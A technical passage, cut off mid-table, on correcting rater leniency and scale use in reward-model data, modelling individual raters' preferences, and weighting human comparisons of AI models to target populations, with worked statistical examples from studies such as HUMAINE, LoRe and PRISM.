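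The two models that failed gave nearly all answers the same one or two scores. That would make a slope very hard to estimate, because the estimate's sampling variance grows as the reward scores get closer together. With human ratings, a small Llama model produced gains on both PRISM and PluriHarms. The failures are a reason to check that a reward model's scores vary before calibrating them, but they are weaker evidence against correcting human raters.

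### What the offset can hide

Raj proves that PEBS leaves each rater's predicted ranking of answers unchanged as long as the slopes are positive, because multiplying every score by the same positive number and adding a constant doesn't change their order. One of the 1,394 PRISM raters had a slightly negative slope, but the model predicted 68.34% of pairwise choices correctly both before and after the correction. Changing the size of the gaps between scores can still affect training, which Raj tested separately.

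The ranking of AI systems can still change if generous people rated one system and strict people rated another, as in the example of contractors and users.

The offset can also reflect more than leniency. Only one person rated each PRISM conversation, so a participant who asked difficult questions and got poor answers would have given low ratings with good reason. The reward model should account for the poor answers, but it predicted only 64% of the choices of people outside its training data. When it scores a poor answer too highly, a fair rater looks strict. Raj found that correcting the offsets still reduced the error after he shuffled the reward scores at random. In that test, an offset can only reflect a person's average rating, whatever the reason for it.

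PluriHarms largely avoids this problem. Its 100 annotators gave 15,000 ratings of 150 prompts, which works out to one per annotator per prompt, so differences in their averages come from the annotators. But on this dataset, correcting only the offsets or only the slopes made predictions worse, while correcting both improved them. How much of the gain came from leniency and how much from slope in PRISM may therefore not apply to other datasets.

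Comparisons between systems are most at risk when each person has rated only one system. Suppose the reward model scores model A 10 points too low, and A's users have rated nothing else. Their offsets will be about 10 points too high, and subtracting them would remove up to 10 points from A's true score. Raters who have judged both systems protect against this, because the same offset is subtracted from their ratings of each.

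### Comparing the strength of preferences within each rater

A pairwise vote records which answer the rater preferred but not how strongly. Developers can look for clues, such as how quickly the rater decided, but these also depend on the rater. One rater might take 5 seconds over an easy choice and 10 over a close one, while a slower rater takes 20 and 40. Comparing their times directly would make the first rater's close choice look like a stronger preference than the second rater's easy one.

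*ResponseRank* (Kaufmann, Keim et al., 2025) avoids the problem by comparing such signals only within the same annotator. It sorts each annotator's choices from strongest to weakest and trains a reward model to produce score gaps in the same order. It keeps only the order of the signals and discards their size, whereas PEBS estimates how each person uses the scale.

The training formula treats the list as a series of draws. The chance of drawing a choice next is the exponential of its predicted score gap, divided by the sum of the exponentials for everything not yet drawn. A dummy item with a gap of 0 comes last in the list, which pushes the model to score the preferred answer higher.

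Suppose the model predicts a gap of 2 for an annotator's stronger preference and 1 for the weaker one. The probability of the correct order is:

e² / (e² + e¹ + e⁰) × e¹ / (e¹ + e⁰) = 0.67 × 0.73 = 0.49

It would be 0.22 if the two gaps were swapped, so training favours the first set of scores. For an annotator with only one comparison, the formula becomes the ordinary Bradley–Terry model.

In simulations where response times did reflect the strength of preferences, the method matched a Bradley–Terry model using 61% to 83% of the data. The results with real annotators were weaker. Kaufmann and colleagues trained reward models on MultiPref and tested them on RewardBench 2, a standard test of reward models:

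- Response times, compared within each annotator, performed poorly. The annotators also had to record reasons and other details, so the times measured more than the decision.
- Annotators' own statements that a preference was slight or clear, also compared within each annotator, raised accuracy by 0.6 percentage points. That difference could easily be chance.
- Agreement among the four people who judged each pair raised accuracy by 3.0 points.

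The method's clearest gain on human data came from the third signal, which compares different annotators' votes on the same pair, rather than from comparisons within annotators. Comparing within annotators is still reasonable for a rating task that records a cleaner signal, such as a single click with nothing else to fill in.

### Learning what each rater prefers

PEBS and ResponseRank both use a single reward model, so neither can represent that one person prefers lists and another prefers paragraphs. Researchers have tried several ways to model such differences.

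One way to model raters separately is to give each rater an output head, a final layer of the network that produces that person's score. All raters share the rest of the network. Davani, Díaz and Prabhakaran (2022) used this design to predict how individual annotators would label text for hate speech and emotion. Fitting a head requires many ratings from that rater. The reward model used for LoRe, a low-rank method described below, represents each answer as 4,096 numbers, so a separate head would need 4,096 coefficients per rater. The model also has no head for someone who wasn't in the training data.

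Another approach represents each rater as a list of numbers, called an embedding, and feeds it into the network along with the text. Jury learning (Gordon and colleagues, 2022) used embeddings to predict how individual annotators would judge online comments, so that a developer could choose the make-up of a "jury" and combine its members' predicted verdicts. Two later methods can also handle new raters. Variational preference learning (VPL) uses a second network to calculate the embedding from a person's past choices. PAL describes each person by an ideal answer, which is a mixture of a few typical ones. In its simplest form, it predicts preferences from how far each real answer is from that ideal.

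Low-rank reward models are simpler. They give rater i the following score for an answer y to a prompt x:

rᵢ(x, y) = wᵢ · f(x, y)

The function f describes the answer with a small number of features, which are the same for every rater. The weights wᵢ express how much rater i cares about each feature. The score is the sum of the features, each multiplied by its weight. Suppose there are two features, structure and warmth. Answer A has 3 for structure and 1 for warmth, and answer B has 1 for structure and 2 for warmth.

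| | Weight on structure | Weight on warmth | Score of A | Score of B | Chance of preferring A |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rater 1 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 2.0 | 1.5 | 62% |
| Rater 2 | 0.2 | 0.8 | 1.4 | 1.8 | 40% |

The two raters see the same features but prefer different answers. In practice, training finds features and weights that together predict the raters' choices. Nobody names the features in advance, and they may not match any simple description.

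The term "low-rank" refers to the table of every rater's score for every answer. With 1,000 raters and 10,000 answers, the table has 10 million entries. If 10 features are enough, 10,000 weights and 100,000 feature values determine every entry. A new rater needs only 10 weights, which the developer can estimate from a few of that rater's choices without changing the features.

### Tests of individual reward models

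Two groups developed this design independently. At Google DeepMind, Barreto, Dumoulin and colleagues (2025) tested it on simulated raters in *Capturing Individual Human Preferences with Reward Features*. They measured 13 properties of each answer, such as length and number of adverbs. Each simulated rater either liked or disliked each property, which gives 2¹³ = 8,192 possible raters. The reward model learned its own features from the raters' choices between answers, without access to the 13 properties.

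After seeing 10 choices from a new simulated rater, the model correctly predicted about 70% of that rater's other choices. Gemini 1.5 Pro and GPT-4o, given the same 10 choices in a prompt, did no better than chance. These results don't show how well the method would work with people, because the simulated raters combined their likes and dislikes by simple addition, as the model assumes, and didn't vary from day to day.

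In a further test, Barreto and colleagues replaced the simulated raters with existing reward models, each trained on the choices of many people. After 50 choices from the new "rater", their method matched or beat a single common model in most cases. But each reward model averages the preferences of the people behind it, so it represents a group rather than an individual. The researchers also removed examples on which nearly all the reward models agreed, so the results come from the more disputed comparisons.

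In *LoRe*, Bose, Xiong and colleagues (2025) used real people's choices. They divided 1,286 PRISM participants into two equal groups, learned the features from one, and treated the other as new raters for testing. Each person supplied about four choices for training, and the rest were held back. The researchers also used 40 paid workers' comparisons of Reddit summaries, split in a similar way but with 50 choices from each new rater. The table gives the percentage of held-back choices that each method predicted correctly. The Reddit results use up to 150 choices per training worker.

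| Method | PRISM, raters in training | PRISM, new raters | Reddit summaries, new raters |
|---|---|---|---|
| Existing reward model, unchanged | 58.8 | 57.3 | 57.3 |
| One Bradley–Terry model for everyone | 64.0 | 61.0 | 64.3 |
| VPL | 64.6 | 58.2 | 62.7 |
| PAL | 70.8 | 59.0 | 63.8 |
| LoRe | 71.0 | 71.0 | 66.7 |

PAL did nearly as well as LoRe on raters in its training data but worse than the common model on new raters. A developer who wants to predict a user population from a sample needs the result for new raters, which a test restricted to known raters would not have shown.

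LoRe's 10-point lead over the common model on PRISM is surprisingly large for four choices per person, especially as 50 choices gave a lead of only 2.4 points on the Reddit data. PRISM's participants and topics are more varied, which leaves more for an individual model to explain. The common model may also have been a weak baseline, because Bose and colleagues trained only its final layer. Raj's reward model, which he adapted more extensively, reached 64% on new PRISM raters. The two studies split the data differently, so their results are only roughly comparable, but the lead over a strong common model may be smaller than 10 points.

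Raj also cites two newer benchmarks of personal preferences. On Personalized RewardBench, published by Ma and colleagues in 2026, the best reward models matched individual users' preferences only 75.9% of the time. On Pref-LaMP, Rezk and colleagues found that reward models' accuracy in predicting choices was only weakly correlated with the performance of AI systems steered by those models (Kendall's tau of 0.08 to 0.31). Ignoring ties, this means that the better predictor led to the better system in just 54% to 66% of pairs, so a few points of accuracy are weak grounds for choosing a method.

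Raters' inconsistency also limits what a model of any one rater can achieve. Ghafouri and colleagues examined 44 cases in which a PRISM participant rated identical answers to the same prompt at least 15 points apart. They judged that 25 concerned content, such as greetings, that gave no basis for a stable preference. Only one seemed to reflect a real but unsettled opinion. A model that fits such ratings closely will learn noise. The fitted weights will reflect how each rater reads the instructions as well as the rater's taste.

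### How many ratings, and from how many people

Raj found that PEBS was more accurate than a common line with five ratings per person but less accurate with three, so he recommends using the common line until a rater reaches five. Fitting a separate line without partial pooling took 20 ratings per person to match the common line's accuracy. These thresholds apply to estimating a slope and an offset for each rater. A model with 32 preference features has more to estimate, and in Barreto and colleagues' simulations accuracy kept rising slightly beyond 30 choices per new rater.

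A developer with a fixed budget must also decide whether to recruit more people or to ask each for more ratings. Barreto and colleagues derived a limit on the gap between a model's error on its training data and its error in the whole population. For m raters who each give n ratings, the main part of this limit is proportional to:

√((variance within raters / n + variance between raters) / m)

The within-rater and between-rater variances refer to the model's errors. Asking each person for more ratings reduces only the effect of the within-rater variance, while recruiting more people reduces the effect of both. Suppose the within-rater variance is 4, the between-rater variance is 1, and the developer can afford 1,000 ratings.

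| Raters | Ratings each | Value of the formula |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 1 | 0.07 |
| 100 | 10 | 0.12 |
| 10 | 100 | 0.32 |

One rating from each of 1,000 people is best by this measure. But the developer can learn almost nothing about a person from a single rating, so they would learn about the population without being able to model its members. A design like the one in the middle row is a compromise.

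A contractor usually rates far more answers than a user does, so partial pooling would leave the contractors' estimates almost unchanged and pull the users' estimates strongly towards the average. If contractors supply most of the ratings, that average will mainly reflect how contractors rate.

Estimates for raters who have not yet rated anything must come from other information. PEBS gives these raters the average slope and offset. Liu and colleagues describe a low-rank model that calculates a rater's preferences from background information, such as age or occupation, so it can make predictions before the first rating. These predictions are the same for everyone with the same recorded background.

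### Missing identifiers and privacy

All these methods require an identifier that shows which ratings came from the same person. Many public datasets, including HelpSteer2, lack one. Barreto and colleagues point out that the identifier can be an arbitrary number. The company that collected the ratings usually had one at some stage.

Adding identifiers only for new raters, after the reward model has been trained, may not be enough. Barreto and colleagues trained an ordinary reward model without distinguishing between raters, then fitted a separate final layer for each new person. The result was no better than the common model. Training on pooled choices had apparently discarded the features on which people disagree, such as a property that half the raters like and half dislike.

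An arbitrary number makes the data only weakly anonymous, because it links everything that one person rated. In PRISM, that includes conversations about politics and religion. The fitted weights are also a profile of the person's tastes, and some may reveal opinions the person never stated. Barreto and colleagues suggest that each person's weights could be fitted locally to save computing resources. This could also protect privacy if the weights stayed on the user's device, but the company could not then use them to adjust a score. To adjust scores, it could instead invite a smaller group of users to take part and explain how it will use their ratings.

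### Whether demographics can replace individual models

Using demographic groups would avoid some of these difficulties, because a company would need only a few facts about each rater. Raj tested whether six characteristics explained PRISM participants' slopes and offsets: age, gender, region, education, political orientation and fluency in English. After he corrected for the number of tests, only the effect of gender on the offset remained significant, and it explained 1.8% of the variance. Demographic facts therefore can't replace information about how each rater marks.

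The effect of gender is also small for whole pools. Raj puts the variance between raters' offsets at 115.7, a standard deviation of 10.8 points. If men and women were equally numerous, gender's 1.8% share of that variance would correspond to an average difference of about 3 points out of 100. A pool with 60% men and one with 40% men would differ by only 0.6 points. This calculation is approximate because it treats gender's share of the variance in the estimated offsets as its share in the true ones.

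Raj's analysis is about how people use the scale. It does not settle whether demographics predict which answers people prefer, as age appeared to do on HUMAINE.

Information about a rater's group can also improve individual estimates. Suppose 50 contractors really mark 20 points above average, and each contractor's estimated offset has a sampling variance of 100. With t² at 150 and an overall average of 0, PEBS would reduce their offsets, and therefore their average, to about +12. But the plain average of the 50 estimates has a sampling variance of 100 / 50 = 2, so we can estimate the pool's average quite precisely, at about +20. Partial pooling reduces the typical error for individuals, but here it makes the pool's average 8 points too low.

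The remedy is to pull each contractor towards the average for contractors instead of the average for everyone. The same applies to a demographic group whose members share a preference and have each given few ratings. Raj warns that raters from underrepresented populations may have given fewer ratings, in which case PEBS would pull them harder towards the majority. In his results, PEBS helped 71.9% of raters and hurt 28.1%, and he recommends checking minority raters separately when their views matter to a decision. The accuracy figures for LoRe and reward features don't show whether those methods represent small groups accurately either, because a method can predict most individuals well and still get a small group's average wrong.

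Either kind of model predicts how each rater would rate each answer, including answers the rater never saw. If only users have rated model A and only contractors have rated model B, these predictions can fill the empty cells that standardisation cannot. They rely on people's reactions to one model's answers carrying over to another's, which the developer can test by asking some users to rate B. How much each rater's prediction should count in the final score depends on the target population.

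## Weighting raters to match a target population

Combining many people's preferences into one score requires deciding how much weight to give each person. Survey statisticians face the same decision, because the people who answer a survey rarely match the population it is about. Their methods also work for AI ratings, with some complications.

### A weight for each group

In post-stratification, the analyst divides raters into groups, such as age bands, and gives each rater a weight:

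weight = group's share of the target population / group's share of the sample

Suppose 1,000 people each compare models A and B once. Most of them are under 45, but half of the target population is 45 or older.

| | Under 45 | 45 and over |
|---|---|---|
| Raters | 800 | 200 |
| Share of sample | 80% | 20% |
| Share of target population | 50% | 50% |
| Weight per rater | 0.5 / 0.8 = 0.625 | 0.5 / 0.2 = 2.5 |
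| Prefer A | 60% | 35% |

Without weights, A wins 0.8 × 60 + 0.2 × 35 = 55% of the votes. With weights, it wins 0.5 × 60 + 0.5 × 35 = 47.5%, so B leads.

The correction makes the result less precise, because half of it now depends on only 200 people. The effective sample size measures this loss:

effective sample size = (sum of weights)² / sum of squared weights

The effective sample size here is (800 × 0.625 + 200 × 2.5)² / (800 × 0.625² + 200 × 2.5²) = 1,000,000 / 1,562.5 = 640. The weighted result is about as precise as an unweighted one from 640 people, and its 95% margin of error is 3.9 percentage points instead of 3.1, so B's lead could be due to chance. If the sample had included only 20 older people, each would have had a weight of 25, and the effective sample size would have been 78. Analysts often cap extreme weights, which leaves some bias but makes the result less variable.

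*Aligning NLP Models with Target Population Perspectives using PAIR* (Eckman, Ma and colleagues, 2025) applied these weights to people who label offensive tweets. The researchers simulated a population in which half the people were more likely than the other half to find a tweet offensive. Only three of the nine labels on each tweet came from the more sensitive half, so those labels got a weight of 1.5 and the other six got 0.75. The researchers applied the weights by duplicating the three labels, which gave each tweet 12 labels but an effective sample size of 8, because copying a label adds no information.

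A classifier trained on the duplicated labels estimated the share of people who would find a tweet offensive about as well as one trained on a balanced set, but duplication did not improve its yes-or-no classifications. For hate speech, which was rarer, weighting helped only on tweets that divided opinion. The simulation was a favourable test of weighting because the two groups accounted for all the systematic disagreement between labellers.

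### People who vote many times

Weighting groups doesn't correct for one person voting far more often than everyone else. Suppose 100 older people cast one vote each and another casts 100. That person supplies half of the group's votes, and a large weight for the group increases their influence on the final score.

Counting votes also overstates how much information they carry. With equal weights, 200 votes have an effective sample size of 200. Applying the formula to people instead, with each person's number of votes as the weight, gives (100 × 1 + 100)² / (100 × 1² + 100²) = 40,000 / 10,100, or about 4. If the frequent voter always votes the same way, the group's average is only about as reliable as the opinions of four people. If that person's choices vary from prompt to prompt, the true effective sample size is somewhere between 4 and 200.

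One remedy is to divide the weight of each vote by the number of votes its author cast, so that everyone counts equally. This discards some information, because 100 votes reveal more about a person's taste than one. A milder remedy is to limit how many votes count from each person, for example to ten. The analyst should also calculate the margin of error by repeatedly resampling people, each with all of their votes, rather than individual votes.

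These remedies require an identifier for each rater. Chatbot Arena's early voters cast an average of 2.7 votes each, but a few enthusiasts could still have cast a large share of the total. If the target is a product's usage rather than its users, frequent users should count for more. The margin of error must still account for the dependence between votes from the same user.

### Estimating small groups

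Weighting by age alone can leave a sample unbalanced in other ways, such as language or politics, but dividing raters by several characteristics at once soon makes the groups very small. *Why Global LLM Leaderboards Are Misleading* analyses about 89,000 comparisons of 52 models in 116 languages. That averages fewer than 800 comparisons per language, and 52 models can form 1,326 pairs, so a typical language has less than one comparison per pair.

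Multilevel regression with post-stratification is a method for this situation. It has three steps:

1. Fit a regression that predicts people's choices from their characteristics, such as age band and party.
2. Estimate the result for every combination of characteristics, using partial pooling to pull combinations with few votes towards the regression's prediction.
3. Average the estimates, weighting each combination by its share of the target population.

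Suppose the sample has 25 votes from older supporters of a small party, and 36% of them favour model A. The regression predicts 55%, based on the choices of older people in general and of the party's supporters in general. The 36% has a standard error of about 10 points, or a variance of 100. If the true figures for such combinations of age and party typically differ from the prediction by 5 points, a variance of 25, the observed figure gets a weight of 25 / (25 + 100) = 0.2. The estimate is 0.2 × 36 + 0.8 × 55 = 51%. With 400 votes, the weight would be 0.8 and the estimate 40%. In practice, a computer estimates all these quantities together, usually on the log-odds scale (the natural logarithm of the odds).

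The method relies on an assumption where data are missing. If older supporters of the party differ from what their age and party would predict, 25 votes are too few to show it, and the estimate will be biased toward the prediction.

### How HUMAINE weights its raters

HUMAINE, Prolific's leaderboard, is the most fully described use of this approach for AI ratings. Petrova and colleagues presented it at ICLR 2026, a machine-learning conference. Prolific sorted participants in the US and UK into 22 overlapping groups by age (three bands in each country), ethnicity (four groups in each country) and political affiliation (three in the US and five in the UK). Everyone who gave full details belonged to three groups, one each for age, ethnicity and politics.

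Each group supplied between 1,848 and 2,636 comparisons, even though some groups are far larger than others in the population. Sampling this way gives good estimates for small groups but makes the national average less precise. Suppose one ethnic group makes up 82% of a population and three others 6% each, and a company recruits 1,000 people from each. Weighting the 4,000 raters to match the population reduces their effective sample size to about 1,460.

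HUMAINE applies its weights to the statistical model's estimates, not to individual votes. The model extends Bradley–Terry in two ways. It allows for ties, following a formula named after Davidson, and it lets each AI model's score vary between groups. The advantage of A over B for a particular rater is:

η = (θA − θB) + (uA − uB) / √3

θA is A's baseline score. uA is the sum of A's adjustments for the rater's age band, ethnic group and politics. Dividing by √3 keeps the combined effect of the three on the same scale as the effect of one. The chances of each result are:

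- P(A wins) = e^η / (e^η + e^−η + ν)
- P(tie) = ν / (e^η + e^−η + ν)
- P(B wins) = e^−η / (e^η + e^−η + ν)

ν sets how often people declare a tie. With ν = 0.22, two equal models tie in 10% of comparisons, about the rate on HUMAINE's question about the overall winner. If A has an advantage of 0.2, it wins 54% of the time, ties 10% and loses 36%.

Partial pooling keeps the group adjustments small unless the votes support larger ones. For each of the three characteristics, the model estimates how much its groups differ. The starting assumption is that they differ little, so a typical adjustment would change an even contest by only 2 or 3 percentage points. With about 24,000 comparisons, the estimated adjustments can be larger than that when groups clearly disagree.

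The last step replaces the individual rater with the population:

θA(population) = θA + (weighted average of A's age adjustments + the same for ethnicity + the same for politics) / √3

Each group's weight is its share of the target population. The models are then ranked by their expected points against all the others, with 1 point for a win and ½ for a tie. Repeating the calculation with many plausible values of the scores and adjustments gives a spread of results, which shows how certain each rank is.

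Petrova and colleagues describe the weights as census data, but neither the US nor the UK census asks about political affiliation. The party shares must come from another source, which the paper doesn't name. Party shares also change much faster than the shares of age groups.

The formula has no term for individual participants, although people could take part more than once. This probably matters little, because the dataset's 119,890 judgements on five questions come from 23,978 comparisons, an average of 1.02 for each of the 23,404 reported participants.

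A more serious simplification is that the model adds up the separate effects of each trait, so it assumes that being over 55 has the same effect on preferences among Labour supporters as among Conservatives. Petrova and colleagues checked this assumption using tie rates. In the US, the combination of age and politics accounted for only 7% of the variation beyond their separate effects. In the UK, the combination of politics and ethnicity accounted for about 50%, though some of that may be chance, as one combination (Black supporters of Reform UK) had only 26 observations. They kept the simpler model because nearly half of the three-way combinations had fewer than 100 observations. Their check also covers only how often people declare ties, and traits could combine differently when people choose between models.

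### Whether weighting changed HUMAINE's ranking

Gemini 2.5 Pro came first in the weighted ranking, with a 95.6% probability of being the best of the 28 models, and DeepSeek-V3-0324 came second. Petrova and colleagues don't publish an unweighted ranking, so readers can't tell what the weights changed. They probably didn't change the winner, because Gemini ranked first among older people in both countries. Young Americans preferred Magistral Medium, but no plausible census shares would give them enough weight to override the other groups.

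Prolific's earlier *HUMAINE* release (September 2025) used 21,352 comparisons of 27 models. It put the probability that Gemini was best at about 97%, and found that differences between groups were "not large enough to fundamentally alter the top-level rankings". That finding applies to the earlier data, but the later results are consistent with it at the top of the rankings.

A stable top rank may seem inconsistent with the average shift of 2.8 places between age groups. But weighting changes an average only if groups disagree and their shares differ from those in the unweighted result. Suppose a model's age adjustments are +0.3 for the youngest band, 0 for the middle one and −0.3 for the oldest. Against a rival with no adjustments and the same baseline, it would win about 59% of decisive votes among the young and 41% among the old. If the bands make up 30%, 30% and 40% of the population,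 the weighted adjustment is:

(0.3 × 0.3 + 0.3 × 0 − 0.4 × 0.3) / √3 = −0.017

Census weighting lowers the model's win rate by less than 1 percentage point compared with equal shares. The effects of young and old raters nearly cancel out, and a census-weighted ranking would conceal an 18-point difference between them. Lower down the leaderboard, where many models have nearly equal scores, even a change this small could move a model by a place or two.

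Both releases found that age matters most, but they rank ethnicity and politics differently. The earlier one found moderate disagreement between ethnic groups and little between political ones. The later one found that politics mattered slightly more than ethnicity, so the two are evidently too close to rank reliably.

HUMAINE weights participants but not their prompts. An AI model classified 71.5% of the conversations as requests for information and 2.4% as requests for technical help. The ranking therefore describes how adults in the two countries would judge the models on the kinds of prompts that paid participants write. A company whose users mostly write code would also need to adjust for the type of prompt.

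### Averaging scores or averaging win rates

As with prompt categories, an analyst can combine groups of raters by averaging either their scores or their win rates. Suppose 30% of raters strongly favour A (log-odds of +3 for A) and the other 70% moderately favour B (log-odds of −1 for A).

| | 30% of raters | 70% of raters | Combined | A's win rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average the log-odds | +3 | −1 | 0.3 × 3 − 0.7 × 1 = +0.2 | 55% |
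| Average the probabilities | 95% | 27% | 0.3 × 95 + 0.7 × 27 | 47% |

The groups, their preferences and their weights are the same in both rows, but A wins in one and B in the other.

Averaging the probabilities predicts the share of votes A would get if the whole population voted, so it is again the better rule for describing the population's choices. Averaging the log-odds gives extra influence to groups whose votes are one-sided. A one-sided vote isn't evidence of strong feelings, since 95% of a group may prefer A while caring very little about the difference, so respect for strong feelings doesn't justify this extra influence.

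HUMAINE's population formula averages on the log-odds scale, combining the scores and adjustments before converting them to win probabilities. Given the differences HUMAINE found between groups, averaging the win probabilities directly would probably give a similar result. If the log-odds in the example were +0.6 and −0.2, both methods would give A about 51%.

HUMAINE's rule also requires less information about the population. Its adjustments for age, ethnicity and party are added together, so an analyst needs only the population share of each age band, ethnic group and party. To average the probabilities exactly, the analyst would need the share of every combination of the three.

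### Different populations with the same ranking

Both rules reduce a population to one number for each pair of models. *Pluralistic Leaderboards* (Haghtalab, Procaccia and colleagues, 2026) shows that this can hide a large dissatisfied minority, even when everyone in the population votes.

They give an example with six models, a to f. In one population, 60% of people rank the models a, b, c, d, e, f, and the other 40% rank them in the reverse order. A second population has ten equal groups, each with a different ranking, but everyone's favourite is a, b or c. In both populations, the model earlier in the alphabet wins every pairing by 60% to 40%, so a Bradley–Terry analysis ranks the models from a to f in both cases.

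Suppose each person tries the top three models on the leaderboard. Everyone in the population of ten groups finds their favourite, but 40% of people in the divided population find only their three least favourite models, and their favourite, f, is ranked last.

Weighting cannot solve this problem, because the sample already matches the population perfectly. The two populations differ in which votes came from the same person, and a table of pairwise results doesn't show that. Breaking down the results by age or country would help only if the 40% shared a recorded characteristic.

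Haghtalab and colleagues propose a standard called local stability. A list of the top k models is stable if, for each model outside the list, at most 1/k of users prefer that model to everything on the list. In the divided population, the list a, b, c fails because 40% of people prefer f to all three, and the limit is one third. The list a, b, f passes because it includes everyone's favourite. A ranking is stable if its top k models form a stable list for every k.

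The researchers simulated users with data from Arena to see whether the problem arises in practice. They took the 20 highest-ranked models, ranked them separately within each of the 20 largest prompt categories, and generated users whose preferences varied around those rankings. When users' preferences stayed close to their category's ranking, the ordinary Bradley–Terry leaderboard's top four and top five failed the test. The leaderboard passed everywhere when preferences varied much more, because no large group wanted the same missing model. The researchers' own methods passed in every case.

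Because the simulated users were based on differences between prompts, the results make the failure plausible but don't measure how many real visitors a leaderboard ignores. The new methods also require several comparisons from each person, with later pairs chosen based on earlier answers, and they assume that people answer consistently, which human raters often don't. A leaderboard that collects one or two votes per visitor could not use these methods without changing how it works.

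### People whom weights cannot represent

A group with no raters has a sample share of zero, so computing its weight would require dividing by zero. Multilevel regression can still produce an estimate for such a group, but only by assuming that its members resemble people with similar characteristics. HUMAINE recruited only adults in the US and UK. Petrova and colleagues acknowledge that this limits how far their results apply elsewhere.

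People can also be missing from a group that looks well represented. Suppose 40% of people over 55 use chatbots regularly, and 60% of those regular users prefer model A, compared with 40% of the rest. The correct figure for the age group is 0.4 × 60 + 0.6 × 40 = 48%. If every older rater is a regular user, the sample estimate will be 60%, and giving those raters more weight will increase the error's effect on the overall result. Nonresponse in hospital surveys causes the same kind of bias. It could be severe for public leaderboards, whose visitors seek out the newest models, and for panels of people who do online tasks for money. Prolific criticises open leaderboards for attracting technically minded visitors, but its own participants also chose to join a website and work on a computer.

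As Eckman and colleagues explain, weighting reduces bias only if the characteristics behind the weights are related to the ratings. Otherwise, it only reduces precision. This is a concern for AI ratings because the usual demographic characteristics explain little of how individuals rate. Familiarity with chatbots or the purpose of a conversation might matter more, but there are far fewer official statistics on them than on age. Some annotators also give false information about themselves, which puts them in the wrong group.

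Weighting groups by population can amplify errors. In *Demographic Pluralism*, Wu, Chen and colleagues (2026) used language models to simulate the opinions of demographic groups. Giving all groups equal weight predicted a population's opinions better overall than weighting them by size, partly because the simulations were less accurate for the groups with the most weight. The study used no human raters, so it doesn't justify abandoning population weights for real votes, but it does give a reason to check the accuracy of the largest groups first, since their errors count the most.

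### Choosing the target population

A company could weight its raters to match all adults, its current users or the people its system affects. In the following invented example, the affected people are the patients of a hospital whose staff use the system to write letters. A's win rate in each age group stays the same, and only the target population changes.

| | A's win rate | Share of all adults | Share of current users | Share of patients |
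|---|---|---|---|---|
| Under 35 | 60% | 30% | 55% | 15% |
| 35 to 54 | 50% | 30% | 35% | 25% |
| 55 and over | 42% | 40% | 10% | 60% |
| A's overall win rate | | 49.8% | 54.7% | 46.7% |

Users prefer A, patients prefer B, and adults as a whole are almost evenly divided.

Weighting raters to match all adults makes the most sense when the score is for the public, for example when a government chooses a chatbot for a service that anyone may need. Good census figures exist for this population, and no company can change them by changing its product. This target also includes people who don't use AI yet but may start. However, it gives a lot of weight to people who will never use the product, and whose first impressions may differ from what they would think after a month of use.

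Current users are the natural target for a company choosing a model for its product next week. They bring the tasks the model will have to do, and the company can take each user group's share from its own records. But the user population is partly a result of earlier models. People who disliked the answers have left, so a company that listens only to those who stayed may keep improving the product for people who already like it. Petrova and colleagues warn of such a loop, in which models tuned on feedback from a narrow, technically minded group serve everyone else less and less well. Comparisons of scores over time also need user shares fixed at one date, or a change in the customers will look like a change in the model.

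Affected people have the strongest claim to be the target population when someone else uses the system on them. The patient who receives the letter did not choose the system, and neither did the subject of a hateful post, who is harmed if an automated moderator misses it. Eckman and colleagues make a similar point about content moderation, where the labellers often differ from the communities that the system affects. But no census counts affected people, and who is affected depends on the use. Someone must also decide whether a person who is harmed badly should get more weight than one who is mildly inconvenienced. And patients can judge whether a letter is clear and kind, but often not whether its medical content is correct.

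An analyst who can't settle on one target population can look for a choice that does reasonably well under many. Khalaf and colleagues start from each group's share of the data and allow up to a chosen fraction of the total weight to move between groups. They then find the model, or random draw among models, with the best result under the least favourable weights. A fraction of zero keeps the weights fixed, while a fraction of one allows any group to be the whole population, so the method optimizes for whichever group is worst served.

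On votes from LMArena and HUMAINE, allowing more weight to move raised the win rate in the worst-served groups and lowered it modestly in the best-served ones. The researchers also derived a formula for how much movement is enough to account for chance in the estimated shares. With four groups and 10,000 raters, it gives about 5% of the total weight. The formula covers only sampling error and assumes that the raters are a random sample of the target population. Accounting for volunteers who differ from everyone else, or for doubt about whose opinion should count, would take a larger fraction, and the analyst has no formula for choosing it.

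## Comparing contractors' scores with users' scores

A company that wants to know what its users think often has far more ratings from contractors than from users. To predict users' scores from contractors' scores, it has to find out how much of any gap between the two comes from differences in prompts, raters and mode (the setting in which they rated).

### Splitting the gap

Suppose contractors and users both rate answers from the same model, and the company sorts the prompts into routine and difficult ones.

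| | Contractors approve | Share of contractors' prompts | Users approve | Share of users' prompts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Routine prompts | 84% | 70% | 78% | 40% |
| Difficult prompts | 64% | 30% | 58% | 60% |
| All prompts | 78% | 100% | 66% | 100% |

The contractors' score of 78% is 12 points higher than the users' 66%. Standardising the contractors' ratings to the users' mix of prompts gives 0.4 × 84 + 0.6 × 64 = 72%. So 6 points of the gap come from the difference in prompts, and the other 6 come from differences in raters and mode combined.

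The same calculation works with any number of categories:

gap = sum of (contractors' share − users' share) × contractors' approval + sum of users' share × (contractors' approval − users' approval)

The first sum is the part due to prompts. Demographers call this a Kitagawa decomposition, after Evelyn Kitagawa, who published it in 1955.

The company could instead weight users' approval rates by the contractors' mix of prompts, which yields 0.7 × 78 + 0.3 × 58 = 72% and the same split. The two methods agree here because contractors' approval is 6 points higher in both categories. If users approved of only 50% of answers to difficult prompts, their overall score would be 61.2% and the gap would be 16.8 points. The formula above would still attribute 6 points to prompts, but using the contractors' mix would attribute 8.4. The formula suits a company that wants to predict users' scores, because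 it gives the score contractors would have given on the users' mix of prompts.

Both parts are estimates. With 1,000 ratings from each pool, the 6 points attributed to people and mode have a margin of error of about 4.5 points.

Those 6 points may also include differences in prompts that the categories miss. Suppose some difficult prompts are hard and the rest are very hard, and both pools approve of 70% of answers to the hard ones and 50% of answers to the very hard ones. If 30% of the contractors' difficult prompts are very hard, contractors approve of 0.7 × 70 + 0.3 × 50 = 64% of the answers. If 60% of the users' difficult prompts are very hard, users approve of 0.4 × 70 + 0.6 × 50 = 58%. These figures match the table, but the whole gap comes from differences in the prompts.

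### Separating people from mode

Having both pools judge the same prompts and answers, called anchor items, removes hidden differences in prompts. If each pool judges them in its usual setting, any remaining gap in scores comes from who the raters are and how their ratings are collected.

To separate people from mode, the company also needs to see how the same kind of person rates in different settings. It could randomly choose some users to rate the anchor items as a paid task with written instructions, and others to rate them inside the product. As in the hospital mode experiments, a difference between the two groups' ratings would then come from the setting. The company could divide its contractors in the same way. Suppose it got these approval rates:

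| | Paid task with instructions | Inside the product |
|---|---|---|
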